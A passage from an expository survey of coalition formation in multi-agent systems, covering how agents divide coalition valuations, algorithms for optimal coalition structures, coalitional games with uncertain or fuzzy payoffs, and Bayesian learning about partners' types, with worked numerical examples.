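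An agent can calculate the last coalition in its block from its own position and the number of agents. It then steps backwards through the block, so it only has to store one coalition at a time. Dividing the coalitions of each size separately keeps the work balanced, since larger coalitions usually take longer to value. If the agents' computers differ in speed, the agents first time themselves on a short calculation, exchange the results and take blocks sized in proportion to their speed.

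Rahwan and Jennings compared the two methods with up to 25 agents and no limit on coalition size. The results for 25 agents were:

| | Shehory and Kraus | Rahwan and Jennings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to divide the work | 109 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Data sent between agents | 1.15 billion bytes | None |
| Memory for coalitions, per agent | 67 million bytes | 4 bytes |
| Repeated valuations | 383 million | None |
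| Largest share minus smallest | 85,817 coalitions | 1 coalition |

The repeated valuations matter far more than the 109 seconds. Twenty-five agents can form 33.6 million coalitions. At one second per valuation, the agents would take about 16 days with Rahwan and Jennings's method and an average of 193 days each with Shehory and Kraus's. The negotiation in Shehory and Kraus's method prevented less than 1% of the 386 million repeated valuations that would have occurred if each agent had valued every coalition it belonged to.

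The comparison puts Shehory and Kraus's procedure at a disadvantage because they intended it for small coalitions. Under their procedure, only a coalition's members value it, so with a limit of four members, no coalition could be valued more than four times. In the test without a limit, the average was about twelve. Rahwan and Jennings say that the relative performance stays broadly the same with a size limit, but this can't be true of the repeated work.

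### Valuing only one's own coalitions

Rahwan and Jennings assume that agents cooperate and report their results truthfully. Their method can assign an agent to value a coalition it doesn't belong to. With six agents, for example, agent 3 has to value the coalition of agents 2, 4 and 5. If the agents are competing carriers, agent 3 has no reason to do the work carefully, and agents 2, 4 and 5 have to give it their delivery data.

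*From Necklaces to Coalitions* presents a method that assigns every coalition to one of its members and divides the work almost equally. Simply assigning each coalition to its lowest-numbered member would divide the work unevenly. With six agents, agent 1 would value 32 of the 63 coalitions, while agent 6 would value only the coalition containing itself alone.

The six agents can be pictured in a circle, in numerical order. The coalition {1, 2, 4} leaves out no agents between 1 and 2, one between 2 and 4, and two between 4 and 1, so its pattern of gaps is (0, 1, 2). Each agent applies this pattern starting from itself, so agent 1 values {1, 2, 4}, agent 2 values {2, 3, 5}, and so on up to agent 6, which values {6, 1, 3}. Rotating the pattern, for example to (1, 2, 0), would give the same six coalitions from different starting points, so the agents use only one rotation of each pattern.

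The method takes its name from combinatorics, where a *necklace* is an arrangement of colored beads in a loop, and rotating the loop doesn't count as a change. Here, one color marks the coalition's members and the other marks the agents left out. An existing algorithm lists the different necklaces efficiently, and every agent can run it without contacting the others.

Trios have four patterns. Three of them, (0, 0, 3), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1), produce six coalitions each, one per agent. The fourth, (1, 1, 1), repeats itself, so it produces only {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. Agents 1, 3 and 5 would all value {1, 3, 5} unless a further rule chose one of them to do it.

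The agents share out the coalitions from repeating patterns by going around the circle and continuing each time from where they stopped:

| Coalitions from repeating patterns | Agents that value them |
| --- | --- |
| {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 6} | 1, 2, 3 |
| {2, 4, 6}, {1, 3, 5} | 4, 5 |
| {1, 3, 4, 6}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 5, 6} | 6, 1, 2 |
| All six agents | 3 |

Each agent still values only coalitions it belongs to. If a pattern produces d different coalitions, agents that would produce the same coalition are d places apart, so any d consecutive agents in the circle produce each coalition exactly once. The other nine patterns give every agent one coalition each. Agents 1, 2 and 3 therefore value 11 coalitions each, and the others value 10. For each coalition size, the number of coalitions each agent values also differs by at most one.

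The paper proves two fairness results for any number of agents. If the rotation restarts for each coalition size, two agents' shares of any one size differ by at most one. If a single rotation continues through all the sizes, their total shares differ by at most one. The paper concludes from its experiments that neither version always achieves both. With 24 agents, restarting the rotation left a difference of 14 between agents' total shares, and continuing it left a difference of 12 between their shares of one size.

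The second version fell short because the program generates patterns of different sizes in a mixed order. If the agents finish each size before starting the next, as in the six-agent example, both limits hold because each size takes up an unbroken stretch of the rotation, and so do all the sizes together. In any case, the differences are tiny compared with the roughly 699,000 coalitions that each of the 24 agents has to value.

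Listing the coalitions takes longer than with Rahwan and Jennings's method. For 25 agents, it took 1.7 seconds in total instead of 0.3. But once the agents also value the coalitions, the difference in total time is less than 5%, even if each valuation takes only 10 microseconds.

Although members have a stake in their coalition's value, an agent might understate the value of one coalition so that the others choose a structure it prefers. Sandholm and colleagues suggest spot checks for a similar problem, in which agents divide up the structures to search. One randomly chosen agent repeats another's search. If it finds a better structure than the other agent reported, it collects a penalty from that agent.

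A check that is certain to find nothing is not worth making, so in equilibrium both agents choose at random whether to do their work. A higher penalty makes checks less frequent and an honest search more likely, and the agents can bring the probability of an honest search as close to 1 as they like by making the penalty large enough. The same check could work for coalition values if a second calculation always gave the same number. But two honest agents using a route planner that makes random choices could get different values, so the penalty would sometimes fall on an honest agent.

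### Finding the best structure from a full table of values

Once the agents have a table of all the values, they can find the best structure by *dynamic programming*. Starting with the smallest coalitions, the method compares each coalition's own value with the best total from splitting it in two. It records the higher figure and reuses it for larger coalitions. The figure for the grand coalition is the value of the best structure.

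This takes on the order of $3^n$ steps, because each agent can be in the first part of a split, in the second part or outside the coalition. For 20 agents, that is about 3.5 billion steps, compared with about 5 × 10¹³ coalition structures.

*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents SEFAR, an algorithm that reduces the work by choosing which sizes of coalition to split. With four agents, for instance, it doesn't need to split trios. It can reach a structure with one pair and two single agents by splitting the group of four into two pairs and then splitting one of the pairs. SEFAR calculates in advance which sets of sizes need the least computation and gives each set to a separate process. For eight agents, it uses three processes, none of which splits coalitions of three or six.

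SEFAR also uses the highest value among the coalitions of each size. A structure with coalitions of one, three and four agents can't be worth more than the sum of the highest values for those sizes. If that sum is no higher than the best total found so far, SEFAR skips every structure with those sizes.

In tests with 15 to 22 agents, SEFAR without this shortcut took at most 7.9 seconds for 22 agents, while two older dynamic programming methods took 19.8 and 24.7 seconds. Some of the improvement may come from running several processes at once. With the shortcut, SEFAR was faster than the leading exact algorithms on some types of test data and about as fast on others, but one of them was faster than SEFAR on one type.

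All of this assumes that the table of coalition values already exists. For 22 agents, it contains 4,194,303 values. If each value took one second to compute, a single computer would need 49 days to fill the table, and 22 agents sharing the work equally would need a little over two days. Cutting the search from 25 seconds to 8 would therefore make almost no difference to carriers in this position.

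If the agents have divided the valuations among themselves, each agent's computer holds only part of the table. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* describes an earlier system, D-IP, that avoids sending the whole table. The agents first exchange only the highest and the average value for each coalition size. The highest values give an upper limit on the total for any combination of sizes, as in SEFAR. The averages give a lower limit on the best total for that combination. For example, structures with coalitions of one, three and four agents are worth, on average, the sum of the averages for those sizes, so the best of them is worth at least that much. The agents can then drop any combination whose upper limit is below another's lower limit, along with many of the values they would otherwise send.

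### Searching among hundreds of agents

In *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (2025), Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues report that the fastest exact algorithm handles only 30 to 40 agents. Their algorithm, SALDAE, handles hundreds or thousands, but without a guarantee of how close its answer is to the best one.

SALDAE starts from a coalition structure and considers merging two coalitions or splitting one. It moves to the most valuable structure it has found and keeps others in memory in case it needs to go back. When it finds a new best structure, it examines structures on a path between the old best and the new one, since these may combine good features of both. Several searches run in parallel from different starting points and avoid examining the same structures.

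On problems with up to 20 agents, SALDAE was given no more time than an exact algorithm needed to find the best structure. For one type of test data, it found the best structure in 91% of cases, compared with 7% and 5% for two earlier heuristics. For hundreds of agents, the best structure is unknown, so the tests could only compare the heuristics with one another. SALDAE did better than the others in most of these tests.

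SALDAE also takes the coalition values as input. No computer could store a table for 1,000 agents, which would have about 10³⁰¹ entries, so in practice a formula or a planner has to supply each value when the search needs it. A merger creates one new coalition and a split creates two, so each new structure requires at most two new valuations. But a search that starts from 1,000 separate agents has 499,500 possible mergers at the first step, and valuing them all would take almost six days at one second each. SALDAE considers only some of the possible changes at each step.

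The large-scale tests gave every algorithm the same running time and used values from standard test distributions, so they don't show which algorithm would do best if valuing each new coalition required solving a routing problem. In that case, a slower algorithm might find a better coalition structure in the same time if it needed fewer coalition values.

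## Coalition values that are uncertain before the coalition acts

Suppose two agents each earn 10 alone. Together they will earn 30 with probability 0.6 or 8 with probability 0.4. They gain money by merging in the first case and lose money in the second, but they have to choose before they know which will happen.

### What the agents don't know

The best response depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the result depends on the outside world, such as next week's orders, both agents know equally little. Suijs and Borm (1996), in *Cooperative Games with Stochastic Payoffs*, point out that this is no problem if agents can wait for the result before choosing their coalitions. The two agents would then merge only in the good case and earn 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26 on average. If they merge without waiting, they earn 21.2 on average, so finding out first is worth up to 4.8.

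Sometimes one agent already knows what the coalition would be worth. Suppose the joint job always pays 30, but the second agent's cost of doing its part is either 0 or 22, and only that agent knows which. If the first agent offers a fixed payment of 11, the second agent accepts if its cost is 0 and declines if its cost is 22, since it would then lose 11. The agents again earn 26 on average, even though the first agent didn't know the cost when it made the offer. Offering to reimburse the second agent's costs would work less well, because it could claim costs it didn't have.

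The result can also depend on an opponent, such as a buyer who might not agree to pay the pair 30. What the agents ask for then affects the odds of agreement.

More computation alone does not remove any of these three kinds of uncertainty, although it reduces uncertainty about how well an algorithm will perform. Agents who meet repeatedly can also revise their beliefs from experience. The *Bayesian core* defines stability in terms of such beliefs.

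### Four descriptions of the same merger

A *probability distribution* lists the possible results with their probabilities. An *interval* gives only the lowest and highest results, here 8 and 30. A set of *scenarios* is a sample of results, for example 30, 30, 8, 30 and 8 from five earlier seasons.

A *fuzzy number* is a range in which every amount has a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. One way to derive a result's degree from probabilities is to add its own probability to those of all other results that are equally or less likely. If a coalition earns 30 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4, then 30 gets a degree of 1 and 8 gets a degree of 0.4. A fuzzy number has no gaps, so the amounts between 8 and 30 also get a degree of 0.4. In practice, people often set the degrees by judgment.

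Whichever description they use, the agents need a figure to compare with the 20 they would earn separately:

| Description | How the agents get one figure | Figure | Merge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution | Mean | 21.2 | Yes |
| Distribution | Mean minus 0.2 standard deviations | 19.0 | No |
| Distribution | Median | 30 | Yes |
| Interval | Worst case | 8 | No |
| Interval | Midpoint | 19 | No |
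| Fuzzy number | Average lower end | 21.2 | Yes |
| Fuzzy number | Average midpoint | 25.6 | Yes |
| Five scenarios | Mean | 21.2 | Yes |

The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6\times 8.8^2+0.4\times 13.2^2}\approx 10.8$, so subtracting 0.2 standard deviations lowers the mean by about 2.2. Subtracting more than 0.11 standard deviations would reverse the choice. The agents treat the fuzzy number as a separate interval at each degree. The interval runs from 8 to 30 for degrees up to 0.4 and contains only 30 above that, so the average lower end is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 30 = 21.2.

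The interval is the same whether the chance of earning 30 is 1% or 99%. It suits agents who have no idea of the odds or who couldn't survive the bad result, but other agents would be ignoring useful information. The scenarios reflect the odds, but only roughly. About 32% of samples of five seasons would include at most two good seasons. The mean of such a sample would be 16.8 or less, so even agents who cared only about the average would not form the coalition.

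### Sharing a random payoff

In the 1970s, Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot replaced each coalition's value with a random variable. Suijs, Borm and colleagues (1995), in *Cooperative games with stochastic payoffs*, later let each agent have its own attitude to risk. If coalition S earns the random amount $X_S$, agent i receives

$$d_i + r_i\,(X_S - E[X_S]).$$

The amounts $d_i$ add up to the mean $E[X_S]$. The shares $r_i$ are not negative, add up to 1 and determine how much of the risk each agent bears. An agreement is in the core if no group could make an agreement of its own that all its members would prefer.

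This definition compares random payments, which is awkward because agents may rank them differently. Suijs and Borm therefore use each agent's *certainty equivalent* for a random payment, which is the sure amount the agent considers equally good. They require that adding a fixed sum to a random payment always raises its certainty equivalent by that sum. A coalition's value is then the highest total of certainty equivalents its members can reach by sharing the risk and choosing their joint action.

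They prove that the random game has a core agreement exactly when the ordinary game with these values has one. The proof works because agents can adjust the fixed amounts $d_i$ to transfer certainty equivalents one for one, as they would money. Once the agents have calculated the values, they can use the standard methods to find a core division.

The rules that Suijs and Borm allow include subtracting 0.2 standard deviations from the mean. If both agents use this rule, the pair is worth 19.0 however they share the risk, and they should stay apart. But if the second agent subtracts only 0.05 standard deviations and bears all the risk, the pair is worth 20.7. The second agent could promise the first a sure 10.3 and keep the remainder, which is 19.7 in the good case and −2.3 in the bad one. The second agent values that remainder as much as a sure 10.4, so both prefer to merge.

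Under other rules, it is better to spread the risk. Suijs and Borm also allow agents with an exponential utility function, such as $u(t) = 1 - e^{-0.03t}$. If both agents have this function, the pair is worth 19.4 when one of them bears all the risk and 20.3 when they share it equally, so equal sharing makes the merger worthwhile.

The core result still holds for agents that judge payments by their median, but a stable agreement could ruin one of them. Such an agent could promise its partner a sure 19 and value its own part at 11, because 11 is what it usually gets. Four times in ten, it would lose 11.

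Agents may not know one another's attitudes to risk. *Stochastic cooperative games of risk averse players and application to multiple newsvendors* (2024) notes that *stochastic dominance* is often used when people's exact utility functions are unknown. One payoff dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given amount, and more likely to exceed at least one amount. Neither merging nor staying apart dominates here, because only the merger can pay more than 20 and only staying apart is sure to pay more than 8.

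### Promises made before the result

Charnes and Granot's *Coalitional and Chance-Constrained Solutions to n-Person Games, II* (1977) divides payment into two steps. The agents first promise one another amounts they have a fair chance of being able to pay. Once they know the result, they adjust the promises to match what they have.

In the first step of the method in *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026), the agents choose a level α between 0 and 1. The promises must add up to the smallest amount t for which the probability of earning t or less is at least α. In the example, this total is 8 for levels up to 0.4 and 30 for higher levels. A group's complaint is the probability that it would earn more on its own than its members have been promised. The *prior nucleolus* consists of the promises that make the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next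 largest, and so on.

For the second step, Granot proposed in *Cooperative Games in Stochastic Characteristic Function Form* (1977) that the agents divide the actual value in proportion to the promises. Two agents who promised each other 15 each would get 4 each in the bad case, for an average of 10.6, slightly more than they earn alone.

The complaints don't include this adjustment, so they can be misleading. If the agents promise 20 to the first and 10 to the second, neither has a complaint, since each could earn only 10 alone. But the second agent would get 10 in the good case and 2.7 in the bad one, an average of 7.1. It would need a promise of about 14.2 to average 10.

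Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham avoid the adjustment by having agents sign a contract that specifies everyone's payment in each possible case. Grabisch and Lorenzini describe two tests of such a contract. If the agents care only about averages, the contract is in the *ex-ante core* when every group's average payment is at least the average it could earn alone. To be in the *ex-post core*, the contract must also give every group at least what it could earn alone in each case. The two agents can meet the ex-ante condition by dividing their average of 21.2 so that each averages at least 10, but they can't meet the ex-post condition because the bad case leaves them only 8 to share when they need 20.

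The second test matters only if the agents can still separate when they learn the result. If the trucks have already made their deliveries, neither agent can go back and earn 10 alone, so each has to accept its part of the 8. If they learn the result before the trucks leave, they can separate, and both will want to.

Agreements that shift risk are more fragile. The agent that guaranteed its partner 10.3 must pay 2.3 of its own money in the bad case, so it will want to leave the agreement unless the contract is binding. Habis and Herings (2011) developed a stability concept for agents who can't make binding agreements. As Grabisch and Lorenzini explain, the payments must be in the core of the game that remains after each possible result. There must also be no group with an alternative that all its members prefer in advance and that would hold after every result. Such an agreement always exists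 if, for every possible result, an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

The agents may also disagree about the odds. Suppose the first thinks the chance of earning 30 is 0.8 and the second thinks it is 0.4. The second expects the pair to earn only 16.8. But if the first guarantees the second 10.5 and keeps the rest, the first expects to get 15.1, and both want to merge.

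Grabisch and Lorenzini's own model allows for such disagreements and for agents who can't assign all of their belief. An agent might assign 0.5 to the good result and 0.3 to the bad one, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The pair's mean is 19 if the agent counts the 0.2 towards the bad result and 23.4 if it counts it towards the good one. The survey calls the first calculation risk-loving and the second risk-averse, but these labels are the wrong way round, since the first calculation gives the lower mean.

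### Stability with intervals

*Cooperation under interval uncertainty* (Alparslan-Goek, Miquel and Tijs, 2009) extends the theory of two-person games to values that are intervals. In this kind of theory, one interval is at least as good as another if both its lower and upper ends are at least as high. The merged pair's interval, from 8 to 30, therefore cannot be ranked against a guaranteed 20.

An agreement can also give each agent an interval, such as 4 to 15. It is stable only if the low end of each agent's interval is at least 10. The low ends must add up to 8, so no stable agreement exists. Another approach checks each possible value of the pair separately. The core is empty if the pair earns less than 20 and contains at least one division if it earns 20 or more. The agents can then see when they would regret merging, but they have no way to weigh the two cases.

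Branzei, Tijs and Gok propose two procedures for turning promised intervals into actual payments once the value of the grand coalition is known. A simple rule is to move every agent the same fraction of the way up its interval. Suppose a pair is sure to earn between 22 and 30 and promises one agent 11 to 14 and the other 11 to 16. If it earns 26, halfway up its range, the agents get 12.5 and 13.5. Both payments would exceed 10 for any result in the range.

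### The fuzzy kernel and the meaning of its grades

The *kernel* is a stability concept that compares agents two at a time. In *DCF-S*, Gerber and Klusch put the argument between two members of a coalition roughly like this: I deserve more if I could gain more without you than you could without me. An agent's *surplus* against another measures its strength in this argument. Among all coalitions that include the first agent but not the second, it is the largest amount by which a coalition's value exceeds its members' current payments. Two agents are in balance if their surpluses against each other are equal, or if the weaker one already gets no more than it could earn alone.

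Gerber and Klusch wrote that "vague" forms of stability still needed basic research. Blankenburg, Klusch and Shehory (2003) then proposed a *fuzzy kernel* for coalitions whose values are fuzzy numbers. The surpluses are also fuzzy, so two agents can be in balance to some degree.

This can happen with a third agent that earns 3 alone and 13 with either of the others. All three together are certain to earn 32, which they divide into 14, 14 and 4. The third agent's surplus against the first is −1, because its best alternative is to work alone for 3 instead of 4. The first agent's surplus against the third depends on what it would earn with the second. The surplus is 2 if that pair would earn 30, and −4 if the pair would earn only 8, because the first agent would then do better alone. The two surpluses are equal if the pair would earn 27, which has a degree of possibility of 0.4, so the first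 and third agents are in balance to a degree of 0.4.

Computing even the ordinary kernel takes exponential time unless the agents limit the size of coalitions. Airiau also mentions a method based on the Shapley value in which agents negotiate payments in pairs when coalition values are fuzzy.

Critics object that a grade of 0.4 has no clear empirical meaning. If a forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.4, anyone can check whether about 40% of them happen. But if one manager grades a result at 0.4 and another grades it at 0.7, it isn't obvious what evidence could settle the disagreement, which can affect whether the agents should merge. If g is the grade of the amounts below 30, the average lower end is 30 − 22g, so the agents should merge when g is 0.4 but not when it is above 0.45. The statistician Dennis Lindley went further and argued that probability is the only satisfactory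 way to describe uncertainty.

Defenders reply that agents without data would have to invent their probabilities too, and that with rough grades they at least don't claim to know more than they do. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who developed much of possibility theory, also showed that a grade can serve as an upper limit on a probability. A grade of 0.4 for everything below 30 would then mean that the pair will earn less than 30 at most 40% of the time, and the agents can check this against experience.

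This second reply answers the objection only for agents who adopt that interpretation. For them, a fuzzy number compactly describes a family of probability distributions, and the average lower end of 21.2 is the lowest mean in the family. Agents who combine grades from several people without agreeing on an interpretation still have no good reason to base their decision about whether to merge on the difference between 0.4 and 0.5.

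### Payments that hold in most scenarios

When agents have a record of past results, they can look for payments that would have been stable every time. *Probably approximately correct stability of allocations in uncertain coalitional games* (Pantazis, Fele and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for agents who each have a private set of scenarios. Its model treats the grand coalition's value as certain and the values of smaller groups as uncertain. The three agents with a sure 32 fit this model, because the only uncertain value is what the first two would earn if they left.

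Two agents considering a merger risk earning too little together, but once all three agents work together, the risk is that the pair could earn a lot by leaving. The *robust core* guards against this by requiring every group to receive at least the most it could ever earn alone. The first two agents would together need 30 and the third would need 3, which is more than the 32 available, so the robust core is empty. If the three earned 36, they could meet every group's requirement.

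The agents usually don't know the most a group could earn, so the *scenario core* uses the highest value in their samples instead. A future value could be higher still. Pantazis and colleagues bound the probability that some group will gain by leaving. Suppose there are N agents, and agent i has $K_i$ independent scenarios, of which s actually determine the chosen payments. The agent's part of the bound is the number $\varepsilon_i$ that satisfies

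$$(1-\varepsilon_i)^{K_i-s}\,(N+1)\,\binom{K_i}{s}=\beta_i.$$

The bound is the sum of these parts. It holds with confidence 1 − β, where β is the sum of the $\beta_i$. For three agents with 500 scenarios each and a confidence of 99%, the formula limits the probability of instability to about 8% before the agents look at the data. With 50 scenarios each, the limit is about 60%.

The bound holds whatever the shape of the probability distribution, but it assumes that future outcomes follow the same distribution as the sampled scenarios. It covers only one division of the payoff. A guarantee for every division in the scenario core needs far more data, because the number of scenarios that matter can grow with the number of coalitions instead of the number of agents. The agents must still calculate every coalition's value in every scenario.

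If the scenario core is empty, the agents can choose payments that minimize the groups' total shortfall across the scenarios. The guarantee is weaker the more scenarios there are in which some group falls short. If the three agents receive 14, 14 and 4, the first two could do better by leaving whenever they would earn 30 together, which happens 60% of the time, so the guarantee is not strong under any formula.

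A milder requirement is that every group receives at least its average value. The first two agents then need only 21.2. Pantazis, Franci and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games*, add a safety margin for agents who estimate the average from a sample. Each group must receive at least the highest average among all distributions within a certain distance of the sample. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. If the sample has a mean of 21.2 and the agents allow a distance of 2, the pair must get at least 23.2, which leaves at most 8.8 of the 32 for the third agent.

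In some applications, the structure of the game guarantees a nonempty core. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (2025) proves this for partners who invest together when fixed nominal values replace the uncertain revenue. The robust core has stricter requirements than the core of this nominal game.

### Choosing partners with private costs

Kraus, Shehory and Taase (2003) studied firms that have to team up to answer a request for proposals. The customer wants a job with several parts, and no firm can do all of them. Everyone knows what the customer will pay, but each firm knows only its own costs, so it can't calculate the profit of a coalition it might join. The time for forming a coalition is also too limited for a firm to question every possible partner.

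The researchers gave the firms a negotiation protocol and simple heuristics for choosing partners. In simulations, the firms' overall payoff was very close to an optimum the researchers had measured experimentally. This suggests that agents can often form good coalitions without knowing the coalitions' exact values. But the evidence comes only from the simulated markets, and the heuristics have no performance guarantee in others.

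The same researchers followed this with a 2004 paper on the advantages of compromising, in which firms accept a smaller share of the profit than they might have got. Compromising can raise a firm's average earnings. Suppose a joint job brings in 30, each of two firms can earn 10 alone, and the partner's private cost is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If the first firm offers the partner 10, the partner accepts only when its cost is 0, and the first firm earns 15 on average. If it offers 14, the partner always accepts and the first firm earns 16. Compromise is more useful when time is short, because a rejected offer also uses up time the firm needs to find another partner.

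### Teams that negotiate with an opponent

A *negotiating team* is a group that bargains with an opponent as a single party. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of four friends who want to buy a holiday from a travel agency. The team's value depends on the deal it gets, so the friends can't calculate that value when they decide whether to travel together. They may also be unable to divide some of the result. They can split the price, but they all have to stay in the same city. Methods for dividing a coalition's earnings are less useful in such cases.

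The team's behavior can change how likely each outcome is. Suppose the two agents from the start of this section are sellers who get 30 if a buyer accepts their price and 8 if the talks fail. At a price of 30, the buyer accepts with probability 0.6. If they ask for 26 and the probability rises to 0.8, their average payoff rises from 21.2 to 22.4 and the standard deviation falls from 10.8 to 7.2. Subtracting 0.2 standard deviations now leaves 21.0, so even the cautious agents should merge.

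The model of Suijs and colleagues can represent this choice because each coalition can have several actions with different random payoffs. But it treats the probabilities as given, so it leaves out the possibility that a buyer changes its behavior once it realizes the sellers will accept less.

Since the exact value is unavailable, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues suggest judging a possible team by how similar its members' preferences are. They cite earlier results in which teams usually did better when their members had similar preferences. Agents rarely know one another's preferences in advance but can estimate them from past negotiations. An online marketplace could also compare customers' purchases, as recommendation systems do.

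Adding members can help or hurt a team. A seller may concede more to a large group of customers, who can damage its reputation with bad reviews. But if the new members want different things, disagreements within the team can outweigh the benefit of the extra pressure. New members may also bring new demands. One friend's request for a late breakfast gives the team an easy point to trade if the hotel doesn't mind, but makes a deal harder to reach if the hotel strongly objects.

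Research on human negotiators is also mixed. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues cite experiments in which the two sides' combined results were better when at least one side was a team, partly because the sides exchanged more information. Some of that gain may go to the opponent, and teams that coordinate badly can do worse than a single negotiator.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues recommend that an agent negotiate alone if it doesn't expect any team to do better. Similarity of preferences helps the agent rank possible teams, but it isn't enough for this decision because it doesn't show how well even the best of them would do.

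## Learning coalition values from coalitions already tried

Agents who work together repeatedly can use the result of each job to choose their partners for the next one. Records of past jobs can also help someone who took no part in them, such as a manager putting together new teams. But even long records cover few of the possible coalitions. Twenty agents can form 1,048,575 coalitions, and trying one a day would take almost 2,900 years.

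### Updating beliefs about a partner

*Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) studies agents who regroup after every project. Each agent has a *type*, which describes its abilities. Every agent knows how likely each result is for each combination of types, but it knows only its own type. Its *beliefs* about the others are the probabilities it gives to each type they might have.

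In their example, a good carpenter has to choose one of two electricians, A and B. The carpenter and the chosen electrician can then take on an ambitious project that pays 1,000 or a moderate one that pays 500. Either project pays nothing if it fails.

| Electrician's type | Chance of success, ambitious | Chance of success, moderate | Carpenter's belief about A | Carpenter's belief about B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
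| Good | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The carpenter expects an ambitious project with B to succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54, so it is worth 540 on average. A moderate project with B is worth 415. With A, an ambitious project is worth 430 and a moderate one 400. If both electricians want the same share, she should choose B and the ambitious project.

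Suppose that project fails. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her belief in each type by the chance that an electrician of that type would have failed, then divides by the total:

| B's type | Belief before | Chance of failure | Product | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

An ambitious project with B is now worth only 370 to her, and a moderate one is worth 391. She should switch to A, although she has learned nothing new about A.

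The carpenter learns about B from the failure, not just about their partnership, so she also lowers her estimate for every other coalition that includes B. Agents can value coalitions that nobody has tried in this way only because they already know what each combination of types would achieve.

### When to try an unfamiliar partner

Suppose the carpenter has worked for years with an electrician she knows to be medium. With this partner, an ambitious project and a moderate one are each worth 400. A newcomer is good with probability 0.2, medium with 0.4 and bad with 0.4, so with the newcomer an ambitious project is worth 360 on average and a moderate one 390. If she considers only the next project, she will never try the newcomer.

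She and her partner lose 40 on average by trying the newcomer on an ambitious project. The project succeeds with probability 0.36, and after a success she would expect the next ambitious project with the newcomer to be worth 544, which is 144 more than with her old partner. After a failure she can go back to her old partner. The average gain on the next project is 0.36 × 144 ≈ 52, which exceeds the loss of 40, so the trial is worthwhile even if only one more project follows.

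A trial on a moderate project would cost less, only 10, but it would be useless here because even bad electricians usually succeed at moderate projects. A success would raise the newcomer's value only to 394, and she would still prefer her old partner.

For the general case, let σ be an agreement that specifies a coalition, its project and each member's share. An agent with beliefs B that gets a share r of the reward R(s) values the agreement at

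$$Q(\sigma,B)=\sum_s \Pr(s\mid\sigma,B)\,\bigl[\,r\,R(s)+\gamma\,V(B_s)\,\bigr],$$

where s is the result, $B_s$ is the agent's updated beliefs, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. V(B) is what the agent expects to earn from then on. In most problems of this kind, V would be the value of the best available choice. Here it is an average over the agreements that might come out of the negotiations, because no agent can decide alone which coalition forms.

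Solving these equations exactly is infeasible except for tiny problems, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compare several approximations. The most successful uses the *value of perfect information*. It assumes that one project would reveal the partners' types and adds the expected benefit of that knowledge to the project's own value. In the example, the newcomer has a 0.2 chance of being good, in which case the next project would be worth 800 instead of 400. That adds 80 to the project's own value of 360, for a total of 440, so the carpenter tries the newcomer. The rule overstates what one project can reveal, but it also counts the benefit for only one later project.

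### The Bayesian core

Agents with different beliefs can disagree about what a coalition is worth, and therefore about whether anyone would gain by leaving. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier introduced the Bayesian core for such agents in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, and the later article gives two versions of it.

An arrangement is in the *weak* Bayesian core if there is no group whose members would all expect, each judging by its own beliefs, to earn more by leaving together. It is in the *strong* Bayesian core if no agent believes there is a group in which it would earn more and the other members would earn at least as much as they do now.

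Suppose the carpenter works with A for half of an expected 430, and B earns 200 alone. She believes that she and B would each get 270 from an ambitious project, but B has a low opinion of her and expects only 150. When tested against pairing her with B, the arrangement with A passes the weak test because B would refuse to join. It fails the strong test because she thinks B would accept.

Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, justify the Bayesian core by showing how it can arise from bargaining among self-interested agents. They also give a condition under which the core is not empty, and an algorithm that checks this in small games.

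An arrangement in the Bayesian core can depend on false beliefs. If everyone wrongly thinks B is bad, nobody works with B, so nobody discovers the mistake. A new result can also make a stable arrangement unstable, as when the carpenter's failed project led her to prefer A.

### Experiments with learning agents

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested their methods on simulated software developers who formed companies to bid for small, medium or large projects. The agents knew one another's roles but not how good the others were. They began either with no idea of the others' quality or with a probability of 0.7 on a wrong quality level. Each run had 500 rounds, and all the agents in a run used the same method. The table gives their average earnings in the last 50 rounds, as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned.

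| Method | 5 agents, no idea | 5 agents, misinformed | 10 agents, no idea | 10 agents, misinformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of perfect information | 50 | 46 | 77 | 74 |
| Treat the most likely type as certain | 92 | 41 | 70 | 55 |
| Consider only the next project | 28 | 35 | 62 | 58 |
| Look one round ahead | 29 | 27 | 40 | 43 |
| Perfect information with one-round lookahead | 29 | 26 | 42 | 46 |

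Value of perfect information was the best method in three of the four settings. Treating the most likely type as certain worked very well with five agents who had no prior information, but much worse when the initial beliefs were wrong. The lookahead methods depend on rough guesses about which agreements the other agents will reach.

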